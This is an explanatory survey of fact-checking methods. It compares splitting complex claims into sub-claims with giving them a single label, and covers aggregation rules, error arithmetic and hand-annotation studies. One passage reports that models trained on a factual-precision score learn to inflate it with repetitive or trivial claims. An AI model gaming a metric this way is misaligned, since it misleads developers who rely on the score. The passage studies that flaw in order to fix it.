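# Verifying Complex Claims Part by Part: Sub-Claim Fact-Checking Compared with a Single Factuality Label

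## What it means to check a claim by its parts

Fact-checking means comparing a claim with evidence to decide whether it holds. A claim from a politician, a newspaper or a language model often asserts several things at once. A checker can judge a complex claim as a whole and give it a single label, which researchers call holistic verification. In decompose-then-verify, or checking by parts, the checker splits the claim into smaller statements, called sub-claims, checks each one against evidence, and combines the results if anyone needs an overall verdict.

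Mitra, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *FactLens* that a single label for a complex claim can obscure its smaller errors. Their example is the claim that the International Olympic Committee (IOC) organizes the Summer Olympics and the Paralympic Games, was founded in 1894 and is based in Lausanne, Switzerland. A holistic check labels the whole claim true. Checking its four sub-claims separately gives true, false, true and true, because a separate body, the International Paralympic Committee, organizes the Paralympics. The checker can then report that the claim is mostly true except for the part about the Paralympics. Mitra and colleagues created this example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often holistic checkers make that mistake.

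### From one text to several verdicts

Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, call decompose-then-verify the dominant framework for checking long model answers and write it as a chain of functions. A decomposer turns a sentence S into sub-claims c₁, …, cₙ. A retriever searches a knowledge source for each cᵢ and returns a set of evidence snippets Eᵢ. A verifier, which may be a model or a person, gives cᵢ a label yᵢ based on Eᵢ. An aggregation rule combines the labels y₁, …, yₙ into one verdict or score. Some versions have more steps. Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Factcheck-Bench*, count eight subtasks because they also filter out opinions and questions early on, and correct the false claims and rewrite the answer at the end.

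Decomposition turns the original text into a list of sub-claims. The IOC text has two sentences and yields four sub-claims. Splitting it only into sentences would keep the Olympics and the Paralympics together, leaving the error in a sentence that is partly right. A language model usually does the splitting. In the pipeline of *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026), the model works through an answer sentence by sentence and must keep negations, quantities, time markers and words like "may", since losing any of them can change the meaning. It splits the answer without access to the evidence, so the evidence cannot influence the wording of the sub-claims.

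Checkers usually split a claim into atomic claims, each of which asserts a single fact and can't usefully be split further. Wang and colleagues admit that "atomic" is subjective. One of their model-written sentences says that Canada is a constitutional monarchy and "as such" has no king. A checker can treat this as one statement or two, but splitting it removes the "as such", which asserts that the second part follows from the first. FactLens therefore includes quality measures that test whether sub-claims still match the original.

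Decontextualisation uses the surrounding text to rewrite a sub-claim so that someone who hasn't read that text could check it. "It is based in Lausanne" becomes "The IOC is based in Lausanne". Replacing pronouns with names is easy, but other words that depend on context are harder to handle. Wang and colleagues give the example of an answer about Canada which states that Elizabeth II is also queen of 15 other Commonwealth realms. Taken alone, "other" refers to nothing, so the sub-claim has to become something like "queen of 16 Commonwealth realms, including Canada". Some systems rewrite the sentence before they split it, and others do both at once. Both face a trade-off that *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) describes between atomic facts, which often lack essential context, and broader statements, which are too coarse for precise assessment.

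The next step is evidence retrieval, in which the system takes a self-contained sub-claim and finds a few relevant passages in a closed collection such as Wikipedia or on the open web. One pipeline in *Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses Wikipedia's search interface to find the five most relevant pages, then returns the top five pieces of evidence for each claim. In the IOC example, a separate search for the Paralympics sub-claim should find pages on who runs the Paralympics, while a search on the whole text might return only general pages about the IOC. Evidence that a system selects for a specific sub-claim is called aligned evidence. Some studies skip retrieval. Mitra and colleagues gave their verifier the evidence that already came with each claim, so that differences in retrieval would not affect their results.

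The verifier then takes one sub-claim with its evidence and returns a label, and the choice of labels matters more than it might seem.

### What the labels mean

A verifier that returns "supported" has compared a sub-claim with particular evidence, which is less than establishing that it is true. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) makes this explicit. It scored biographies written by language models by asking whether Wikipedia supported each statement, not whether the statement was true in some global sense. The two usually coincide, but in one case Wikipedia was inconsistent. A table accurately listed one award that the film *Kick* had brought its director, while a prose passage mentioned various awards. A verifier that had retrieved only the prose would have labeled a false statement supported. Human evaluators in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared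 Task* (2024), a competition for fact-checking systems, likewise had to label each claim on the evidence a system had found, so the same claim could be labeled supported on one system's evidence and refuted on another's.

"Contradicted" is also different from "not enough evidence". A passage that names the International Paralympic Committee as organizer contradicts the IOC sub-claim, but one that lists some of the IOC's duties without mentioning the Paralympics leaves the matter open. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) wanted the annotators of *FEVER*, a large collection of claims with human labels, to be strict about this. If the claim was "Shakira is Canadian" and the evidence called her a Colombian singer, their preferred label was "not enough info" rather than "refuted", because people can hold two citizenships.

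Many pipelines do not distinguish between statements that the evidence contradicts and statements that it merely fails to support. Min and colleagues' annotators could mark a relevant statement only as supported or not supported. The researchers later reviewed 30 "not supported" statements from PerplexityAI, a system that searches the web before it answers. For 13 of them, they found a single Wikipedia sentence that contradicted the statement. Another seven were unsupported because a whole page did not mention the claimed fact. For example, neither the article on the actress Julia Faye nor the one on *Cleopatra* mentioned the other. That omission may be decent evidence that she was not in the film, but it is a different kind of evidence from a direct contradiction. *Stick to What You Know* uses both schemes, with a two-label verifier for building training data and elsewhere a verifier that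 adds the label "not known".

Wang and colleagues add a label for evidence that partially supports a claim. In their example, the claim is that Elon Musk is founder, CEO and chief engineer of SpaceX, but the evidence passage mentions only that he is CEO. The label is needed because the claim still combines three assertions. If the three are checked separately, the passage supports one and doesn't mention the other two.

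### Putting the verdicts back together

Take the four IOC verdicts again: true, false, true, true. What the whole claim gets depends on the aggregation rule.

The all-must-hold rule treats sub-claims as joined by "and", so a claim is true only if every sub-claim is, and the IOC claim is false. Mitra and colleagues use this rule to compare their sub-claim labels with holistic ones, and *Averaging Bias* (2026) applies it to sentences in summaries. The rule ignores degree, so a biography with one error in forty statements gets the same verdict as one with forty errors. A scheme with three labels also needs a convention for claims in which no sub-claim is contradicted but at least one is unsettled.

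The share-supported rule counts instead. For an answer y whose atomic facts form the list A, and a knowledge source C, Min and colleagues define

f(y) = (number of facts in A that C supports) / (number of facts in A)

and average this over all the answers a model gives, leaving out the prompts it declines. The result is the model's factual precision. The IOC text scores 3/4, or 75%. The appeal is that bad answers become distinguishable: in their own illustration two biographies score 66.7% and 10%, where the strict rule would give both zero.

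The formula rests on three stated assumptions: it is beyond dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact counts equally, and the source does not contradict itself (the last fails in the *Kick* case). It also measures precision, not recall, so a text stating only that the IOC is based in Lausanne would score 100%. The score also depends on how the decomposer splits the text. If it had kept the founding date and the headquarters together, the IOC text would have two correct sub-claims out of three. If it had listed the false sub-claim three times, the score would be three out of six. The all-must-hold verdict would be "false" with any of these splits.

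A third option is to give the verdicts to a model or a person for an overall judgment. For the IOC text, that gives "mostly true, except for the Paralympics", which is roughly what a sensible reader would conclude. The judge can also weigh the importance of each part. If the text had been an answer to the question of who runs the Paralympics, the same four verdicts should lead to a much worse judgment than "mostly true". However, no formula determines the outcome, and two judges may disagree. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVeriTeC*, used human judges for 4,568 real-world claims. One annotator turned the reasoning behind a published fact-check into questions and answers, averaging 2.6 questions per claim, and gave a provisional verdict. Another annotator, who saw only the claim and those questions and answers, gave a new verdict. Roughly a quarter of the claims went through a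 second round of annotation, and the researchers discarded any claim on which the verdicts still disagreed.

Some rules mix these approaches. For long answers, Magomere and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the verifier's scores and pass the answer if it exceeds 0.5. If the verifier gave the IOC sub-claims scores of 0.95, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.95, the ordinary average would be about 0.73, but the harmonic mean would be about 0.17, so the answer would fail. Because one very low score sharply reduces the harmonic mean, this method behaves much like a softened all-must-hold rule.

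### Why one label is so common

A single label makes sense when a claim has little to split. FEVER contains 185,445 claims, each marked supported, refuted or not enough info, and its annotators wrote each claim around a single fact. Thorne and colleagues advised spending no more than two or three minutes per claim. Agreement among five annotators was 0.68 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Still, about 17% of the claims needed evidence from more than one sentence. For example, checking that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States takes one page to locate the riots and another to confirm the county's rank.

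Checking by parts takes more time and money, mainly because there are more claims to check. Wang and colleagues needed 15 to 30 minutes for a text of 50 to 150 words, even with a purpose-built tool. Their 94 texts contained 661 claims worth checking, or about seven each, so each claim took roughly two to four minutes, which is close to the FEVER pace. Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography.

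Journalists have another reason to give a single rating, which is that many people don't read the full article. PolitiFact, an American site that checks politicians' statements, uses six ratings from True down to Pants on Fire. *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013) defines Half True as partially accurate but missing important details or taking things out of context. When a statement contains several assertions, the editors look at each one and then rate the overall accuracy. The rating is therefore an overall judgment of the kind described above, and the article sets out the individual pieces. In Reporters' Lab's *PolitiFact at 15* (2022), PolitiFact's founder concedes that reducing a complex check to Half True is subjective, but defends it as a service to readers who may not want a 1,000-word article.

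Single ratings are also easy to compare. PolitiFact's Louis Jacobson told iMEdD, a Greek journalism organization, in 2026 that the site had by then checked 1,300 statements by Donald Trump; the median rating over the first 1,000 was False. A thousand lists of sub-claim verdicts would have no obvious median. A single label can also capture a problem that doesn't appear in any one part of a claim. Schlichtkrull and colleagues have a label for conflicting evidence and cherry-picking, which covers claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context, so every sub-claim might be rated true.

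Giving several claims a single rating can mislead readers. Nieminen and Sankari (2021), in *Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks*, found that 279 (33%) of a random sample of 858 checks did this. A reader who sees Half True may think each part is half true when one is true and another false, so Nieminen and Sankari would rate the parts separately. Critics they cite reply that a checker sometimes has to combine claims to take account of context. In one such case they discuss, a politician correctly quotes the average salaries of politicians and teachers, but the comparison is unfair. Nieminen and Sankari would rate the comparison as a separate claim. That seems to work here, but only because someone noticed the implied comparison and wrote it down.

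### What advocates expect from splitting

Mitra and colleagues expect three benefits from checking a claim by its parts. First, it should locate the error, because each verdict applies to one small statement. Min and colleagues found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so errors often need locating within a sentence. But a verdict on the wrong sub-claim points the reader to the wrong place. Second, splitting should focus retrieval, since a narrow statement makes a narrower search. FactLens could not test this because it supplied the evidence in advance. Third, the explanation should be clearer, with each sub-claim tied to its own evidence or to the lack of it. The four verdicts on the IOC are easy to read, but on one set of long chatbot answers, the decomposer of Magomere and colleagues produced about 30 sub-claims per answer. Only a study of readers could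 show whether people are better off with 30 verdicts.

Many advocates also expect splitting to make the overall verdict more accurate, and a comparison in FactLens favours splitting when claims have many parts. Researchers often test this separate claim with a score called macro-F1. For each label, F1 combines precision (the share of cases given that label that deserve it) with recall (the share of cases deserving that label that get it), and macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores over all labels. If 90% of the claims in a test set are supported, a checker that always answers "supported" is right 90% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only about 0.47.

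*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, published in early 2026, found that splitting a claim improved verification significantly when each sub-claim had its own aligned evidence and a reliable label. When evidence was gathered only for the claim as a whole, or the sub-claim labels were noisy, the gains shrank and sometimes became losses.

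## What splitting can gain and lose in principle

Some of these gains and losses follow from arithmetic and logic, whatever model does the checking.

### What one label leaves out

A claim with n sub-claims, each either true or false, has 2ⁿ possible patterns of verdicts. Under the all-must-hold rule, only the pattern in which every sub-claim is true gets the label "true". The rule labels the rest "false", which is 15 of 16 patterns for the four IOC sub-claims and 1,023 of 1,024 for ten sub-claims. The label "true" loses no information, because it means every sub-claim is true. Information is lost only for false claims, which somebody has to correct, because the label "false" doesn't identify which sub-claims are wrong.

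This argument is about reporting and doesn't show that splitting makes the overall verdict more accurate. A holistic verifier may well detect the error about the Paralympics and still return only "false". Whether a pipeline that splits claims reaches the correct overall verdict more often depends on how its errors combine.

### How verifier errors add up

Suppose a verifier catches a false sub-claim 85% of the time and wrongly rejects a true one 5% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and the example assumes that errors are independent. The pipeline combines the verdicts with the all-must-hold rule.

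Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of true parts and rejects 85% of false ones, with independent errors, and a claim passes only if every part is accepted. A true claim with four parts then passes 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of the time. If one part is false, the claim passes only when the verifier misses that part and accepts the other three, which happens 0.15 × 0.95³ ≈ 13% of the time. The pipeline rejects the claim in the other 87% of cases. In 73% of cases (0.85 × 0.95³), it flags only the false part. In another 12%, it flags the false part and at least one true part. In the remaining 2%, it misses the false part and rejects the claim only because it flagged a true one.

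Now compare a holistic verifier that passes 92% of true claims and rejects 65% of false ones, whatever their length.

| | Split into 4 parts | Split into 10 parts | Checked whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claim passes | 81% | 60% | 92% |
| Claim with one false part fails | 87% | 91% | 65% |
| Average of the two | 84% | 75% | 79% |
| Only the false part flagged | 73% | 54% | not applicable |

Splitting gives a higher average than the holistic verifier at four parts but a lower one at ten. For n parts the average is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹, which drops below the holistic figure between seven and eight parts. At 30 parts, roughly the number that Magomere and colleagues' decomposer produced for long chatbot answers, only 21% of entirely true answers would pass. To pass true ten-part claims as often as the holistic verifier does, the part-by-part verifier would have to cut its false alarm rate for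 each part from 5% to below 1%.

The average also depends on half the claims being true. If nine in ten are true, the holistic verifier is right 89% of the time and the four-part pipeline 82%. If nine in ten contain an error, the holistic verifier is right 68% of the time and the pipeline 87%. Splitting makes a checker stricter, so it is useful where errors are common or where missing one would have serious consequences.

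Locating the error suffers less as claims get longer. The verifier has an 85% chance of flagging the false part, however many true parts surround it, but the average number of wrong flags per claim rises from 0.15 at four parts to 0.45 at ten. A person who follows up every flag will find the error just as often but spend more time checking true parts.

A softer aggregation rule changes these numbers. Under the harmonic-mean rule described earlier, with scores of 0.95 for accepted parts and 0.05 for rejected ones, one rejected part fails an answer with ten parts (0.34) but not one with 30 (0.59). Beyond 20 parts, the rule no longer fails a true answer over a single false alarm, but it also passes a false answer when only one part is rejected.

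Voting theory studies a similar problem. When a group must decide a complex question, its members can vote on each part and derive the conclusion, or vote on the conclusion directly. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, compared the two procedures using the Condorcet jury theorem, which shows that majorities of independent, better-than-chance voters are more reliable than individuals. Voting on the parts was always better at reaching the truth for the right reasons. It was usually also better at reaching the truth regardless of the reasons, but in some cases a direct vote was more reliable. Hartmann and Sprenger (2012), who generalize the model, argue that people quite often want the reasons right as well as the decision, and a fact-checker who has to publish a correction certainly wants both. The analogy is loose because a majority of many voters averages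 out individual mistakes and a single verifier doesn't, but the distinction between right verdicts and right reasons also matters in the worked example.

### When the assumptions fail

Independence is probably the least realistic assumption in the example. King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, work out what remains without it. Their method estimates whether an AI agent completed its task by splitting "the agent succeeded" into sub-claims, giving each a probability and multiplying. If the sub-claims have probabilities p₁, …, pₙ and one knows nothing about how they are related, the probability that all of them hold lies between

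max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) and the smallest of p₁, …, pₙ.

The same bounds apply to the chance that a verifier accepts every part of a true claim. If it accepts each true part 95% of the time, that chance is between 80% and 95% for four parts and between 50% and 95% for ten. If errors are independent, the chances are 81% and 60%, near the bottom of those ranges. If false alarms cluster in the same claims, more true claims pass, because the mistakes affect fewer claims. In the extreme case, the verifier wrongly rejects either all the true parts of a claim or none of them. A true claim then passes 95% of the time however many parts it has, and the pipeline rejects a claim with one false part 85% to 90% of the time.

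Errors on related judgments seem to cluster. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) studied a single verifier judging groups of related model outputs during training and found substantial dependence between its errors, possibly because whole groups came out right or wrong together. Those outputs were not sub-claims of one claim, and differences in difficulty between prompts could produce the same pattern. Still, sub-claims from one text share a subject and often a source, so a verifier's mistakes on them are probably related. This is clearest when sub-claims overlap. King and colleagues point out that multiplying the probabilities of overlapping sub-claims can count the same doubt more than once and make the combined probability too low.

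In their own tests on agent tasks, however, multiplication gave better-calibrated confidence than the other rules that need no training. This may be partly because the models' overall confidence estimates were far too high, and multiplying lowers scores.

Having several models vote on each sub-claim can reduce the noise from a single verifier, but correlated errors limit this gain too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine model judges were wrong together on 51 items, about 5% of the total, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was about as informative as 2.2 independent judges.

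The other doubtful assumption is that the holistic verifier does equally well at every length. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, combined statements from chatbot answers into texts of one to nine statements and had a verifier judge each text as a whole. Its F1 score fell from 0.94 for one statement to 0.62 for nine. Part of that drop may come from a changing mix of labels, since one refuted statement made the whole text count as unsupported, and F1 is sensitive to the mix. But even a modest decline would matter in the worked example, where splitting a ten-part claim does better again once the holistic verifier catches fewer than 58% of false claims, down from 65%.

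Hu and colleagues put the trade-off into a formula. Let A(k) be the verifier's accuracy on an input of complexity k, with k_o for the original text and k_d for the average sub-claim. Let e be the chance of an error from a single retrieval, and E the combined error from splitting the text and retrieving evidence for every part. Splitting helps when

A(k_d) × (1 − E) > A(k_o) × (1 − e).

Suppose, for illustration, that E is 15% and e is 5%. For a weak verifier with 90% accuracy on simple statements and 70% on complex ones, splitting raises overall accuracy from about 67% to 77%. For a strong verifier with 95% and 90%, splitting lowers it from about 86% to 81%, because the verifier already handles complex text well and the small gain from simpler statements doesn't make up for the added noise. Hu and colleagues did not measure the two error terms separately, so the formula is more useful for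 explaining why results differ than for predicting them. Controlled comparisons have found both gains and losses.

### The score depends on how one counts

The share-supported rule avoids the harsh all-or-nothing verdict, but its score can change even when the text does not. In the earlier IOC example, listing the false sub-claim three times lowers the score from 75% to 50%, and listing a true one three times instead raises it to 83%.

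Ordinary differences between decomposers can change the score. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites a comparison in which the average number of sub-claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 32.9, depending on the splitting method. One false sub-claim would lower the score by about five percentage points at the low end of that range and three at the high end. The same paper gives the example of a woman who won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. A decomposer can leave that as one statement or split it into three, about the medal, the event and the date. If only the year is wrong, the score is zero with one statement and 67% with three.

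A model can also inflate its score by repeating claims or stating obvious ones. In *Core*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that a biography of Joe Biden that repeats ten times that he is a human would earn a perfect score. They found that models trained to produce obvious or repetitive text easily exceeded 80% factual precision while conveying almost nothing. This matters most when developers use the score as a training target, because training will push the model toward such shortcuts.

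To fix this, they choose which sub-claims count before verifying them. They drop any sub-claim that another selected one already implies, and they require most of the remaining ones to follow from the original text. They also weight each sub-claim by how surprising it is, given statements that are true of nearly any subject, such as "this person exists". The weight is −log P(c | H), where c is the sub-claim and H is the set of those statements, so "Biden is a human" gets a weight near zero.

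As a useful side effect, the weighting keeps a compound statement whole when the compound is less likely than the product of its parts' probabilities. For example, splitting "The coin landed heads and tails" gives one true part and one false part, so an impossible statement gets half credit. Under the selection rule of Jiang and colleagues, it scores zero.

Even with duplicates removed, a wrong founding date and a wrong answer to the user's question each count as one false sub-claim. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) proposes weighting sub-claims by their importance to the question. On questions with a single answer, its weighted precision fell from 73% for normal responses to 49% for responses with the key information wrong, while unweighted factual precision was less sensitive. When the key information was missing, weighted precision barely moved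 (72%), because precision only measures the claims a text contains. Weighting also adds a step that can go wrong, since a model has to rank the sub-claims.

If a claim counts as true only when all its sub-claims are true, the verdict doesn't logically depend on how many sub-claims there are. In practice, though, each extra sub-claim gives the verifier another chance to mark something true as false. Near-duplicates add less to this risk because the verifier's errors on them tend to coincide.

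### True parts, false whole

The arithmetic so far depends on the assumption that a claim is true exactly when all its sub-claims are. For this to hold, the claim must imply each sub-claim, so that one false sub-claim refutes it, and the sub-claims together must imply the claim, so that it is established if they are all true. King and colleagues base their method on this equivalence but concede that a language model's splits won't always satisfy it.

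The second requirement fails whenever the list of sub-claims omits a stated relation between the claim's parts. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, give the deliberately silly example that the population of Tokyo is about 14 million because Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan. Both parts are true, but the causal link between them is false. Comparisons can be lost in the same way. "Spending rose faster under this government than under the last one" may be split into two true sub-claims, that spending rose under each government, which leave out the comparison, the only disputed part. Hu and colleagues list missing causal, comparative and contrastive links among the errors they found in cases where checking the whole text gave the right verdict and splitting led to the wrong one.

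Splitting a conditional claim can break the equivalence, because a decomposer may drop the condition or state it as fact. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, discuss a chatbot answer about what would happen to the price of gold if demand for gold jewelry disappeared. An existing decomposer kept the statement that the price could drop by 20–50% or more but dropped the "if", which leaves a much bolder prediction. Mitra and colleagues show the opposite mistake. A decomposer may extract "growth in 2024 is the same as in 2023" from the claim that net sales will reach 30 million if growth in 2024 matches 2023, though the original claim doesn't assert that growth will match. If growth differs, the all-must-hold rule rejects a forecast that may have been sound.

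Such omissions are common enough to affect scores. Liu and colleagues had four annotators examine 451 sub-claims that this decomposer took from chatbot answers. The annotators judged about 13% incomplete, and about half of those had lost a condition. In a separate set, chosen because it was rich in such problems, 24.9% of the incomplete sub-claims received a different verdict once annotators restored the missing context. Far fewer sub-claims were then supported and more were contradicted, so the omissions had made the answers in that set look more accurate than they were.

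A text can also mislead by omission. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), which examines how facts from news articles survive discussions between AI models, notes that even when many facts survive, they can mislead if caveats or counterevidence have been dropped.

### Facts about different people with the same name

Chiang and Lee studied in detail how a text can be false when it combines true statements about different people with the same name. A model that looks up "Dick Hanley" may find one Wikipedia page about a swimmer and another about an American football figure. In one biography, Llama-2-13b-chat wrote that Hanley was born in 1936, which is true of the swimmer, and died in 1970, which is true of the other man. Wikipedia supports each statement, so the biography's factual precision is 100%, even though the person it describes never existed.

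To see how often this happens, they drew 500 shared names at random from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, with an average of 4.6 people per name. For each name, they retrieved five Wikipedia passages, which could concern several of those people, and asked language models to write a biography using only those passages. Annotators then checked 100 biographies from each of three models in two ways. Under the standard score, a sub-claim counted as supported if any of the pages supported it. D-FActScore first grouped the sub-claims that a reader with no background knowledge would take to be about one person, then matched each group to the best-fitting Wikipedia page and counted a sub-claim as supported only if that page supported it.

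| Model | Standard score | D-FActScore | People a reader would see, per text | People actually described, per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-2-13b | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Llama had a higher standard score than Tulu but a lower D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee attribute this to Llama copying sentences from the retrieved passages, which keeps each sentence accurate but doesn't separate facts about different people. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person it found, so its score dropped less.

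These models are old, and the researchers chose names that invite confusion, so the 16-point gap is weak evidence about ordinary biographies. The experiment does show that the standard score can rank two systems in the wrong order because it ignores how the parts fit together. An automated version of D-FActScore ranked the three models in the same order as the annotators did but scored them up to eight points higher, so it missed some places where the models mixed up different people.

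### Can a checker add the missing links?

Defenders of splitting can reply that these are failures of particular decomposers. If a text contains "because", the decomposer should list the causal link as another sub-claim. It can also list "The Dick Hanley born in 1936 is the man who died in 1970", which is false. D-FActScore is in line with this reply, since it still checks every part separately and only adds a rule about which parts must share a source.

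Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) test this fairly directly in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. They took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, had a model break each one into events, shuffled the events and had the model retell them as though they had happened in the new order. In one example, a man is violent before his girlfriend goes out with someone else. The reordered version puts the outing first, which makes her seem to blame even though each event is still accurate on its own.

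Zheng and colleagues measured how well different checkers separated the honest versions from the reordered ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. GPT-4o-mini scored 50.45 when it split the text into atomic facts in the style of Min and colleagues, and 64.23 when it judged the text whole. Zheng and colleagues' own checker, which splits the text, verifies the parts and also compares the order of events in the text with their order in the source, scored 65.25.

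So the reply partly works. Adding the right link raised the checker from guessing level to nearly 15 points above it, but that was only one point better than having the same model read the whole text. On the subtlest reorderings, the new checker did slightly worse than the whole-text reading (57.87 against 58.57). Its designers also knew in advance that only the order could be wrong, whereas a checker of real claims doesn't know in advance what could be wrong.

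Liu and colleagues tried the more general version, in which three language models look for causal and temporal links that the decomposer has missed and the system adds each one as a new sub-claim. The average number of missing links per answer fell from 1.22 to 0.76, so more than half were still missing. A different decomposer that produced fewer and longer sub-claims missed only 0.51, because it cut fewer links. Another option is to leave the sub-claims unchanged and show the verifier the full claim while it checks each one.

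Adding links between sub-claims also gives a checker more to verify and more chances to raise a false alarm. Ten sub-claims have 45 possible pairs and 30 have 435, so a checker has to choose which relations matter. Even a plain sequence of ten events needs nine links, which makes 19 things to verify. With the 5% false-alarm rate of the worked example, a true account would pass 38% of the time instead of 60%. Links may also be harder to verify than the facts they join, because a source that reports two events often doesn't say whether one caused the other.

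Misleading omissions are the hardest case for the reply. The text never states the false impression, so a decomposer that works faithfully from the text can't extract it. Someone first has to notice what a reader would conclude, as with the unfair salary comparison that Nieminen and Sankari discuss. By then, most of the checking has happened outside the list of sub-claims.

Taken to its limit, the reply means checking the whole claim as well as its parts. *Characterizing Deep Research* (2025), which proposes a way to score AI-written research reports, does something close to this. It multiplies each main claim's own score by the average score of its sub-claims, so a false main claim gets zero even if all its sub-claims are correct. In the worked example, adding the holistic verifier's verdict as a fifth check on a four-part claim would raise the share of false claims rejected from 87% to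 95%, if its errors were independent of the others. But it would also lower the share of true claims that pass from 81% to 75%, so average accuracy would rise by only about one point.

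## What people found when they split and labeled claims by hand

Political claims often depend on something they never state, and Chen, Sriram and colleagues (2022) give some idea of how often in *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims*. Their dataset, ClaimDecomp, holds 1,200 claims from PolitiFact and 6,555 yes-or-no sub-questions about them. They kept only claims with more than three verbs in order to select complex ones. For each claim, two freelancers with experience in literature or politics worked separately. Each read the claim and the paragraph in which PolitiFact justified its rating, wrote the questions that the paragraph answered, usually two or three, and answered them yes, no or unknown.

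### Questions that the claim doesn't state

Chen and colleagues sorted the questions for 100 claims into literal questions, which follow from the claim's wording, and implied questions, which take outside knowledge to think of. They found about two literal questions and one implied question per claim.

One of the claims is a Facebook post from January 2021. According to the post, Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, had put $1.25 million into Tesla shares one day before President Biden ordered the whole federal fleet to go electric. The annotator wrote three questions:

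- Did Pelosi buy that much Tesla stock the day before the order?
- Does the order require all federal vehicles to be electric?
- Were the purchases improper insider trading?

The third question is implied, since the post never mentions insider trading. PolitiFact wrote in its paragraph that the post misrepresented both the purchases and Biden's policies but didn't explain how, so the annotator answered "unknown" to the two literal questions. Only the implied question got a firm answer, which was "no." A decomposer that used only the post's wording would have missed that question, even though it mattered most.

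Over three quarters of the implied questions needed either domain knowledge, such as how a legal process works, or background on the claim. Another 17% were about what the speaker meant to suggest, as in the Pelosi case. The remaining 7% were about statistics, such as whether the country with the most gun deaths also has the highest rate.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the answers could reproduce PolitiFact's rating. They took the share of "yes" answers and divided the range from 0 to 1 into six equal bands, one per rating. The Pelosi post scores 0 out of 3, which puts it in the lowest band, Pants on Fire. On 50 claims, this rule matched the exact rating 29% of the time, compared with 23% for always guessing the most common rating, a gain of about three claims. The gap was wider on macro-F1 (0.30 against 0.06), and the rule's average error was about one step on the scale. When one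 of the researchers removed irrelevant questions, roughly one for every three claims, exact matches rose to 45%.

Because people answered these questions with the fact-check in front of them, verifier errors probably explain few of the misses. The bigger problem is that the rule weights every question equally. One claim said that the stock market rose when Donald Trump was elected and fell when Barack Obama and George W. Bush were, and presented this as Wall Street's instant reaction. Two answers were yes and two were no, so the rule rated the claim Half True, one step higher than PolitiFact had.

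One objection to these findings is that annotators who have read the fact-check already know what to ask, unlike a checker who starts from the claim alone. Chen and colleagues' own results support this objection. They trained a language model, T5-3B, to write the questions and counted how many of the annotators' questions it recovered. Given only the claim and basic context such as the speaker and date, the model recovered 74% of the literal questions but only 18% of the implied ones. When it could also read the justification, it recovered 95% and 50%.

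T5-3B is a small model that predates ChatGPT, and a current model would probably do better on questions that need domain knowledge. Questions about background are harder, because somebody may have to look up the facts that prompt them. Chen and colleagues accept this and suggest alternating between searching and writing questions. Their test is also a little unfair to the model, because it counts only questions that the annotators wrote. For one claim by Biden, a version of the model generated a question about whether Trump was responsible for a rise in the murder rate. The annotators hadn't asked this question, which the researchers considered good but less important.

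Annotators who have read the fact-check can still fail to write useful questions. Those who worked on QABriefs, an earlier dataset, had also read it. Given a TV ad that said Representative Andy Barr took $36,550 from payday lenders, they asked what payday lenders are and what percentage of US troops use one. ClaimDecomp's annotators, who were told to write yes-or-no questions tied to the claim or its justification, asked whether Barr had received the money and whether he had voted to weaken restrictions on the lenders.

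### How errors are spread through a text

Annotators of text written by language models have measured more directly how often a single label covers both supported and unsupported claims. Min and colleagues sampled 183 people with Wikipedia pages, ranging from famous to obscure, and asked three systems for a biography of each. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, split the sentences into draft facts, which annotators corrected. A separate group of freelancers with fact-checking experience then marked each fact as supported by Wikipedia, not supported or irrelevant.

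One sentence said that the singer Ylona Garcia had appeared in TV shows such as *ASAP*, *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* and *Maalaala Mo Kaya*. It was split into eight facts. Wikipedia supported four, including her appearance in *ASAP*, but not her appearances in the other two shows. The annotators marked the last two facts, that those two programs are TV shows, as irrelevant because they matter only if she was in them. The sentence's factual precision is therefore 4/8, or 50%.

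ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 facts on average. The 40% of sentences that mixed supported and unsupported facts is a high share, but much lower than chance would produce. With ChatGPT's overall score of 58%, more than 80% of sentences with four or five facts would be mixed if errors fell at random, so the errors must cluster. One likely reason is that ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, so many sentences were probably entirely right or entirely wrong, and a single label is enough for those.

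The scores are outdated because the systems date from 2022 and 2023. The last row below is recalculated from the published label shares.

| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts per biography | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| Factual precision | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Factual precision without irrelevant facts | about 49% | about 65% | about 85% |

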